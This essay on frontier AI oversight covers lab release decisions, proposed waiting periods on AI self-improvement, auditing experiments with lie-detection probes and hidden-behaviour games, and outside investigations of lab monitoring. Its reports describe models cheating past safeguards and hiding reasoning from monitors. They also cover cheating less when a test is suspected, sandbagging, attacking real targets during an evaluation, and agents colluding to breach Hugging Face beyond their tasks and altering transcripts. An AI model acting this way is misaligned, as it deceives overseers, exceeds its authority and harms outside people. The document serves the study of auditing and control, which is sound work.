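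Labs still need money to pay for those computers, though. One reader of *Model access for third-parties* asked how they could keep revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The essay had called it plausible that Mythos-class models would be the last that almost anyone could buy, and its author's reply put the chance of that at perhaps 10%. Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic has released Fable 5.2.

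In late November, Mills reported on conversations with more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, staff had found the models difficult, if not impossible, to control. According to the report, part of the problem is reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to get around safeguards when cheating earns a higher score. Sources also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote out a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Mills also links unreleased models to the breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

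An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither spokesperson, as quoted by Axios, disputed that the companies have much stronger models in-house.

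All the sources are unnamed and some work outside the two companies, so readers can't tell how many employees share these fears. People who are alarmed also have more reason to talk to a journalist. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that at least one model failed its developer's alignment tests, and the Riemann proof is good evidence that Anthropic has a stronger model than any it sells. There is much less public evidence that these models are beyond control.

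### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that would delay some internal uses of new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), outlines possible legislation. He still rejects a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

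The proposal is about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. Labs have done this in modest ways for years, for example by having models write code that filters training data. Amodei wants to prevent the extreme case, in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, without human intervention or understanding. He suggests making a lab wait after it trains a significantly more capable model, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using that model to improve future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

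As an experiment, Anthropic will begin with 14 days for each model that advances the frontier. The company is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain before the dangerous point, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

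The real delay would probably be even shorter, because a lab could keep doing research with its previous model during each wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions and are based on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait, and would rather pause AI research altogether while the United States negotiates with China.

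Amodei's rule would not by itself give outsiders access to anything. If a 90-day wait had applied to Mythos Preview from 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff began using it, they could have started using it to develop its successor on 25 May, two weeks before the public could buy Fable 5. During the wait, they could have used it for anything except improving future models, possibly including building products that compete with those of Anthropic's customers.

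### Patel's amendment

Patel supports the waiting period but wants the lab to sell the model while it waits. Under his amendment, no lab could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. He hopes that labs would learn from public use how to align their models, that the public and governments would become aware of what AI can do, and that the leading company would not gain too much power. A week earlier, Brinton had made the simpler proposal that labs use only publicly released models for their own research.

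The amendment does not force a lab to release every model it trains. The lab could take as long as it liked to add safeguards, and the public version could have filters that the internal version lacks. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable had also been publicly available. If Fable 5 had counted as the public version of Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have had to wait until 7 September to use Mythos Preview for that research. Lawmakers would need to decide whether the waiting period pauses when a government takes a model off sale, as happened to Fable. If it does, an export order could also keep a lab from using its own model for research.

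The obvious danger of public release is misuse, since a determined user might eventually find a prompt that defeats the safeguards and get help with a biological weapon. Patel answers that if a lab cannot trust its safeguards with the public, it should trust them even less when building the next model. He thinks the problems a lab must solve before public release are a subset of those it must solve before self-improvement. He argues that monitors that miss a user making a bioweapon would also miss AI agents poisoning their successors' training data.

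This argument is persuasive for a model that deceives its developers, which many of Mills's sources seem to fear, but less so for a model that does what people ask. An obedient model could be dangerous if millions of strangers used it and fairly safe if only vetted employees did, so a lab could reasonably use it for research and still refuse to sell it.

Public release might also reveal less about safety than Patel hopes. AdamYedidia found the essay very convincing but doubts that 90 days without trouble would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use in developing its successor. Patel also suggests that a released model might refuse to do frontier machine-learning research, to stop foreign adversaries from using it for their own self-improvement. The public would then never see how the model behaves when doing the work that the rule is supposed to make safer.

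Theft seems a weaker objection, because customers never hold the weights. Hosting a model with cloud companies creates more places to steal it from, but a lab also has to protect the weights of a model it keeps internal.

Copying is harder to deal with, because competitors could train their own models on the released model's answers during the 90 days before its developer could use it for AI research. The refusals Patel suggests would keep them from getting direct help with that research, but not from collecting answers about code or mathematics. American competitors would at least be subject to the same rule, while Chinese labs would face one only if China agreed to it. Brinton believes the United States could keep its lead anyway. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for a purely American slowdown to make the risks very small.

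Any such law would also need to define public release. Otherwise, a lab could start the waiting period by releasing a version that hardly anyone used because it was so expensive or had such tight usage limits, or one with filters broad enough to hide the abilities that matter most. With a reasonable definition, evaluators would get at least three months with some version of each model before the lab used that model to help build the next one.

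## Experiments on what deeper access lets an auditor find

Public release mostly gives evaluators black-box access. Whether that is enough depends on what they are looking for. To test this, researchers have planted faults in models or collected replies they know to be lies, then compared how well auditors with different kinds of access find them.

The debate has long been about how far an auditor should be able to see into a model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) also considered how many queries the auditor can send and how large a detection model the auditor can train, and varied all three together.

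### From a grid of experiments to a level curve

Goyal and colleagues simulate the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can get from the model and returns a verdict. Their procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should measure, such as whether a reply is a lie.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor measures it.
3. Design a probe, and train it on examples for which the right answer is known.
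4. List the auditor's resources and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and score a probe for every combination of amounts.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination, so that a clumsy design doesn't look like a shortage of resources.
7. Connect the combinations that earn the same score.

At the lowest level of access, an auditor sees only the model's final answer. The next level adds the numbers behind the answer, such as the probability of each word. Further levels add the model's hidden layers (the successive stages of its calculation), beginning with the layer nearest the output. The paper uses "compute" to mean the size of the probe rather than computing time.

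The lines from the last step are level curves, like the contour lines that connect places of equal height on a map. If *P*(*r*) is the best score an auditor can get with the resources *r*, the level curve for a score *c* contains every *r* for which *P*(*r*) = *c*. If a curve runs from a lot of access and little data to little access and a lot of data, the auditor can trade one for the other. If it runs parallel to the axis for some resource, more of that resource doesn't change the best score.

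In the lie-detection results, a probe's score is the chance that it rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply (known as AUROC), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the model Mistral, a probe with word probabilities and 1,000 labelled replies scored 0.856. A probe that also had one hidden layer, but only 100 replies, scored 0.849, so ten times as much data made up for the lack of a hidden layer. On the model Qwen, the probe with the hidden layer scored 0.983 with 100 replies, and no amount of data tested brought the probe without it to that level. That probe scored only 0.884 even with 3,000 replies.

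Working auditors can't run this procedure, because it requires every level of access and the right answers in advance. It also gives only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve, since a better method might do more with the same resources. The researchers ran each combination 64 times, and their contour charts show the best run, which slightly overstates how well an auditor would do. The lie-detection scores given here are averages.

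### Fairness gaps and swapped answers

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's approval rates for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers, which make yes-or-no decisions, on artificial data. They rewarded unequal treatment in some and penalised it in others to produce gaps of many sizes. Each probe received 4 to 100 queries with a classifier's responses and had to estimate that classifier's gap on a scale from 0 to 1.

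For moderately large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A fairness gap is a difference in the model's decisions between groups, so an auditor can measure it from those decisions and mainly needs more of them. With 5,000 queries for each group, an auditor could skip the probe and compare the two approval rates directly, with a standard error of at most 0.01.

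The second task was to catch a developer who cheated by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 classifiers and made the swaps hard to spot by choosing substitute inputs that were similar to the original but got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

Probes that received only the final answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. Adding the number behind the answer raised the average score by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, plausibly because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. Even with every layer, the average was only about 0.69, although that includes probes that had only one query per classifier to learn from. Beyond about 100 queries per classifier,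 more data hardly helped.

How much access helps an auditor here depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In a side experiment, the researchers chose substitutes without matching the confidence, and the confidence value behind the answer was then enough for near-perfect detection. A developer could also forge the hidden layers, which none in the experiment did, though forging many layers consistently is harder than changing one answer.

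Of the three tasks, this one comes closest to the problem that academics had with Facebook's faulty dataset.

### Lies by language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models that anyone can download: Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The replies came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset in which a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and an instruction that the user doesn't see tells the model either to be truthful or to deceive. For example, when told to deceive, Llama replied that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a type of traditional cuisine. A false reply counted as a lie only if the model got the same statement right under neutral conditions.

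The table gives average scores for the largest probes. Every column includes the text of the reply and its word probabilities.

| Model | 100 replies, no hidden layer | 100 replies, one hidden layer | 3,000 replies, no hidden layer | 3,000 replies, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.691 | 0.849 | 0.883 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.788 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.728 | 0.936 | 0.915 | 0.984 |
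| Qwen | 0.701 | 0.983 | 0.884 | 0.996 |

One hidden layer near the output added 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when it was trained on 3,000 replies.

The paper concludes that, on average, more data does not replace access, because 3,000 replies without a hidden layer (0.90) do worse than 100 replies with one (0.92). That average depends heavily on Qwen. The extra data does clearly better on Mistral, and the two do equally well on Gemma. Without Qwen, the averages are 0.910 for more data and 0.905 for the hidden layer. The amount of data needed to make up for missing access varies so much between models that it would be risky to write a fixed amount into a rule.

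The experiment probably also understates what an auditor can do with text alone. The text-only probe received each reply as a compressed count of its words, so it could detect the style of a lie without being able to check the claim. A person or another language model could recognise that Bishkek is not a type of cuisine. The probes on the hidden layers also had information that the text-only probe lacked, because the researchers recorded those layers while the model processed the whole conversation, including the instruction to deceive. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly have learned to recognise this instruction.

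Their tests on other kinds of lies make this more likely. With the most data and full access, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on unfamiliar kinds. In one unfamiliar kind, a user states a harmful purpose and the model deliberately picks a wrong answer. The probes did no better than guessing on these lies for Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47), and probes that used no hidden layers did slightly better. On average, more training replies made the hidden-layer probes worse at unfamiliar lies, presumably because they fitted the familiar kind too closely. On Llama, the unfamiliar setting where the probes worked best was one in which some instructions again told the model to lie.

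An auditor looking for lies that a model tells without being instructed to has few labelled examples of them, so the 0.67 figure better indicates how well a detector would work for that auditor than the 0.99 figure. Detection is also harder when lies are rare, and about half the replies in the experiment were lies. If only one reply in 1,000 were a lie in real use, a detector that caught 95% of lies and wrongly flagged 5% of honest replies would give the auditor about 53 false alarms to read for every lie it caught.

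### Searching for a fault nobody has described

A probe looks for one known fault. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested a more open-ended search, which they called an auditing game. They trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, a form of reward hacking (earning high grades in unintended ways). Three of four teams found the objective without being told what it was, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only an API.

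The result is suggestive, but only one team lacked deep access, so skill or luck could explain its failure. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training documents. The documents can reveal an objective to someone who never looks inside the model, so the game can't show that seeing the weights made the difference. The same people can't play again, because they now know the answer.

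Sheshadri and colleagues made the search repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained copies of Llama to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

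The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The tools that helped most did not look inside the model. The best one raised success to 58.0% by having the model continue raw text outside the chat format, using many varied prompts written by a second AI model. Similar tools had the model write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%) or begin its answer with words the auditor chose (51.6%).

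White-box tools raised the auditing agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models given the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered the success rate by more than 3 percentage points. One tool, which adjusts a model's internal values to make it more honest, cut the success rate across all models to 22.3%. The adjusted models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

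The internals contained useful evidence, but the agent often failed to use it. In one group of models, it discovered their opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that lists concepts active inside the model. In another case, the same tool pointed to competitive programming, where the hidden behaviour lay, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent was Haiku 4.5, a small model even in 2025, so a stronger one might get more from the same tools.

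The three best tools in this study need more than a normal chat interface, so the results support a richer form of black-box access than most customers have. They don't show that public access is enough. Many of the researchers work for Anthropic or belong to its fellowship programme, and labs would benefit from a finding that outsiders don't need to look inside their models. But the team released the models and the agent, so outsiders can check the result.

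### Why the results disagree

Goyal and colleagues found that access to a single hidden layer made lies much easier to detect. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by Parrack and colleagues in which white-box lie detectors were only slightly better than black-box ones, while the agent that searched for hidden behaviours did best with black-box tools. Model size can't explain the whole disagreement, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama was used in both the lie-detection task and the search for hidden behaviours.

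The strength of the black-box method probably matters more, since an agent that can ask follow-up questions is harder to beat than a word count. The auditors also started with different knowledge. A probe trained on thousands of labelled lies can learn which internal values matter, but an agent that doesn't know what it is looking for has to interpret many noisy readings.

Other faults may leave no clear sign in a model's answers. In a second auditing game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. A sandbagging model's poor answer can look just like a weak model's.

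For this reason, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, doubt that one aspect of access can replace another. Their examples include backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only after a certain trigger. If the trigger is a particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, too many for an auditor to find the trigger by chance with any realistic number of queries. With the swapped answers, too, more queries were useless to an auditor who saw only the final answer.

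But Charnock and colleagues write that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, because word probabilities give precise estimates from fewer samples. This fits the level curves. One resource can replace another only when the answers contain the evidence and the auditor just needs more of it, as with fairness gaps.

### When a model suspects a test

An auditor learns little from testing a model's behaviour if the model behaves differently outside the test. But a model can also suspect that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states to look for cases in which this suspicion affected a decision. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), reports that an AI judge connected the suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts,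 up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

A small experiment suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, also on LessWrong, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the older Fable 5.1, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

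Clean test runs are weaker evidence if a model cheats less when it suspects a test. Suppose an auditor sees no cheating in ten runs. A model that cheats in 34% of runs, whether tested or not, would produce ten clean runs less than 2% of the time, so the auditor could be fairly confident that the audited model cheats less often than that. But a model that cheats in only 7% of runs when it recognises the test, and 34% elsewhere, would produce ten clean runs 48% of the time. Running more queries solved the problem with fairness gaps, but it doesn't help here because it only gives a more precise estimate of the 7% rate.

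Apollo Research (2026) warns that it will become harder to detect when a model has recognised a test, since more capable models should be better at concealing this. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports from pre-release tests that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are already weakening.

Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it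 said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real. A model's suspicion that it is being tested therefore weakens a reassuring result much more than an alarming one.

With white-box access, an auditor can look for suspicion that the model doesn't mention, as Anthropic did, or suppress the internal signal associated with tests and see whether the behaviour changes. Neither method is reliable yet. Anthropic's figure depends on an AI judge's reading of the model's internals, and the false confessions from the honesty tool show that changing internal values can create faults as well as reveal them. But an auditor who has only text depends on the model to state its suspicion.

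### Two scales for writing requirements

"Deep access" is too vague a term for a law or contract. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels and try to match them to the standards in the European Union's code of practice for AI models.

Access Level 1 gives evaluators black-box access before release, including to a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and basic information about its training and safety measures. They get at least 20 business days, whereas some evaluators of Claude models in 2025 had a week or less. Evaluators at this level can offer only basic assurance, which means they looked for obvious problems and reported what they found.

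Access Level 2 adds word probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the responses of its safety filters, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. Charnock and colleagues class such fine-tuning as grey-box access. Level 2 access lets evaluators judge more reliably what the model can do when someone tries hard to draw out its abilities, and how well its safeguards work.

Access Level 3 gives evaluators full white-box access, the lab's internal test reports, and details of the training data for more than 20 business days. This should let them make the most accurate estimates of the limits of a model's abilities and check the lab's own safety results. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model.

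The lie-detection results suggest a gap in this scale. The list for Access Level 2 includes word probabilities but no hidden layers, although the first hidden layer brought the largest gain. The probes received only 256 numbers per reply from that layer, averaged over the reply's words and compressed. A lab could supply similar data without sharing the weights, so auditors may not need Level 3 access to get it.

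Goyal and colleagues want rules to specify access, data and compute together for each purpose. On Qwen, one hidden layer and 100 replies were enough to score 0.95 on the familiar kind of lie. On Mistral, the largest probes needed the same layer and 1,000 to 1,800 replies to reach that score.

The other scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) from Brundage and colleagues, measures how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company. Auditors at the lower levels accept more information without verifying it.

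| Level | Time and access | Example of a permitted conclusion | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, a few internal documents | Tests found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
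| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, sample logs, safety documents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the lab's own tests, and the lab followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, power to examine anything | The lab has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
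| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on computer chips, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | The lab has kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, both only with heavy investment.

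Ranking high on one scale does not guarantee ranking high on the other. For example, an evaluator with three weeks of white-box access might discover a dangerous ability that no black-box test would have revealed, but still not know whether the lab follows its own release procedure.

Test awareness also limits what an auditor should conclude at AAL-1. Three weeks of API testing without misbehaviour is weak evidence that a model behaves well elsewhere if the model suspected it was being tested. AAL-2 partly addresses this problem by having auditors use model internals to investigate sandbagging.

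The experiments support only the technical half of the assurance scale. None of them tested whether logs, interviews or safety documents help an auditor catch a company that breaks its own rules, and these sources make up much of the difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Goyal and colleagues say researchers could extend their procedure to documents and logs. This would require companies, or realistic simulations of companies, whose misconduct the researchers already knew about.

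## What evaluators working with the labs were allowed to see

Evaluators have begun to use logs, documents and staff interviews inside labs. METR has done most of this work. The table compares its main engagements with tests by AISI and Apollo Research. Redwood Research, a partner in one of METR's engagements, is a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

| Evaluator and subject | What they could use | What was missing or restricted | What they could conclude |
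|---|---|---|---|
| METR: GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | API, safeguard-free version, raw reasoning | OpenAI's internal systems | Estimates of ability that METR did not consider robust |
| AISI: GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | The model and its full reasoning | Full reasoning of the older models used for comparison | Some comparisons are uncertain |
| Apollo Research: GPT-5.6 Sol, before release | The model's output in alignment tests | Tests that the model would not suspect | Suspicion in 16% of samples, so good results count for less |
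| AISI: Claude Mythos 5, July 2026 | Version without cyber safeguards, live internet | Mythos 5.1, the next version | The model sometimes attacks real targets |
| METR: Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, three weeks in March 2026 | Work inside Anthropic by one METR employee | All but a subset of the monitoring systems | The monitoring had gaps; no verdict on the whole |
| METR and Redwood Research: the Hugging Face breach, six days in July and August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, the agents' messages, talks with nine OpenAI researchers | The main model; questions about safeguards; OpenAI could redact non-public information | A detailed account of what the agents did and why, mostly for one week |
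| METR: misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 2026 | The internal version of the report | All other evidence; Anthropic could veto or redact, but cut nothing | Risk probably low, but METR might have missed a higher one |
| METR: automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Private version of the risk report, extensive internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative | Risk low, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

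### Testing before release

METR's access to Sol was good by current standards. According to replies to *Model access for third-parties*, around 2023 outsiders could send a Slack message to get GPT-4's base model, which OpenAI had not yet trained to act as an assistant. Labs were always more careful with finished models that don't refuse requests, which are more useful for measuring dangerous abilities. Outsiders may now need the government's approval to use any unreleased frontier model, according to one reply.

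AISI had even more freedom with Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model ran without its cyber safeguards and was deliberately given access to the live internet. These conditions let the model attack real people, but a tester with the public version might never have seen the supply-chain attack, because the safeguards could have stopped it.

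Labs therefore have good reason to care where safeguard-free versions run. Anthropic found four other incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without permission, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four to tests built by one outside partner. The tests told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. These incidents support building better test environments, and perhaps testing on a lab's premises, more than they support keeping evaluators away from safeguard-free models.

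US federal agencies had leverage over OpenAI that the other evaluators lacked, because Sol's general release was waiting on the government. AISI could not make Anthropic share Mythos 5.1, and METR cannot delay a launch.

Each of these tests covered a single model around the time of its release. METR (2026) now thinks periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for judging misalignment risk.

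### Testing a lab's own monitoring

In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside a lab could start operating outside its control. The companies had no right to approve publication. METR says deeper access let it put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed, but it did not design the pilot to hold companies robustly to account.

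In March, one METR employee also spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier lab's internal systems. The tester found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. This is solid evidence that the system had gaps, but one person testing part of it for three weeks cannot show that few vulnerabilities remain.

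A similar METR exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found gaps. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). OpenAI also wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

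### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data. The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

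The attackers gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could change its private source code, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, The Decoder reported.

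OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model behind most of the attack as a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of this prototype, and the rest were copies of Sol. Outsiders could have bought access to Sol, but they could not have learned how the prototype behaved by testing public models.

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its findings. On 29 July, it also agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

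The agreement listed seven questions the investigators could ask: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and when, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the benchmark had contributed. Six of these resembled questions that METR had proposed for such investigations the day before. OpenAI asked for the question about the benchmark to be included.

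### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of an intrusion. That search made sense for finding the attack but was poorly suited to learning what the other agents were doing. When the investigators pointed out the limitations of their data, OpenAI invited them back for two days and then for another two. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board.

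The extra time let the investigators correct at least one basic misunderstanding. They had thought a recurring name in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on the third visit that it referred to an agent, usually one that had organised much of the other agents' work.

The investigators could also check how complete their data was. They took a random sample of 100 messages and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Giglietto checked Facebook's data in much the same way, but in this case both sets of data came from OpenAI, whose systems the investigators could not search themselves.

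Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and three people working ten hours a day for six days would have had about eight minutes for each, so the evaluators had AI agents based on Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 worth of computing, which is about as much as Brundage and colleagues expect a whole AAL-1 audit to cost.

An ordinary customer could not have done this analysis, even with enough money. Sol's cybersecurity filters interfered with it until OpenAI turned them off for the investigators. OpenAI also raised their per-minute text-processing limit to ten times its starting level.

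The AI readers made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data and inventing differences between two datasets. Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR had to consider whether it might be covering for other agents. METR did not notice Sol lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed. The agents under investigation had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and METR cannot rule out subtler changes.

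Even so, the access produced findings that a log of commands could not have provided. METR concluded from the agents' raw reasoning that they were mainly trying to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked, whereas The Decoder had reported that they were trying to steal test solutions. The agents could already produce the right answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way, a check that OpenAI had never implemented. The reasoning also showed that agents joined the attack despite noting that it was outside their assigned tasks.

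### What the limits on the investigation blocked

The investigators could not query the prototype because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it left the investigators with only a record of what had happened. They could not rerun the model under slightly different conditions to see whether clearer instructions would have stopped it, how often it would attack, or whether it would have done something worse.

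In AISI's work on Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues could recreate the model's attack in simulation because they still had the model. At OpenAI, one researcher suggested that the agents joined in because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate. The investigators could have explored this by giving the prototype the same tasks with and without messages from other agents, but they had neither the model nor permission to pursue the question.

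OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. In a conference talk, it had described agents using unauthorised message boards during training since May and breaking further into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both fell outside the investigation, so METR could not judge whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or how far the agents eventually got.

METR's scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes. METR could explain why the agents attacked, but not why OpenAI took so long to notice, and it could not say whether the same thing could happen again. OpenAI addressed the failure of its safeguards in its own report, which METR did not see before publication or try to verify.

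The most important omission for the public may be how the prototype learned to behave this way. OpenAI redacted some of the context about the prototype's training and use. The agreement excluded the origins of the behaviour and whether the prototype might influence products indirectly, for example by producing training data for them. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the problem was confined to the prototype or could reappear in models they use.

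OpenAI's other redactions seem to have mattered less. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. Readers cannot check those paraphrases. However, METR says the public report notes any other redaction that was important to METR's conclusions.

### Agreeing that risk was low

While the breach was under investigation, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a general assessment of the dangers from the models it had by 15 July. These included Model 2, which the company does not plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February.

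Anthropic's argument relies on the claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. It also argues that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder or less general misalignment.

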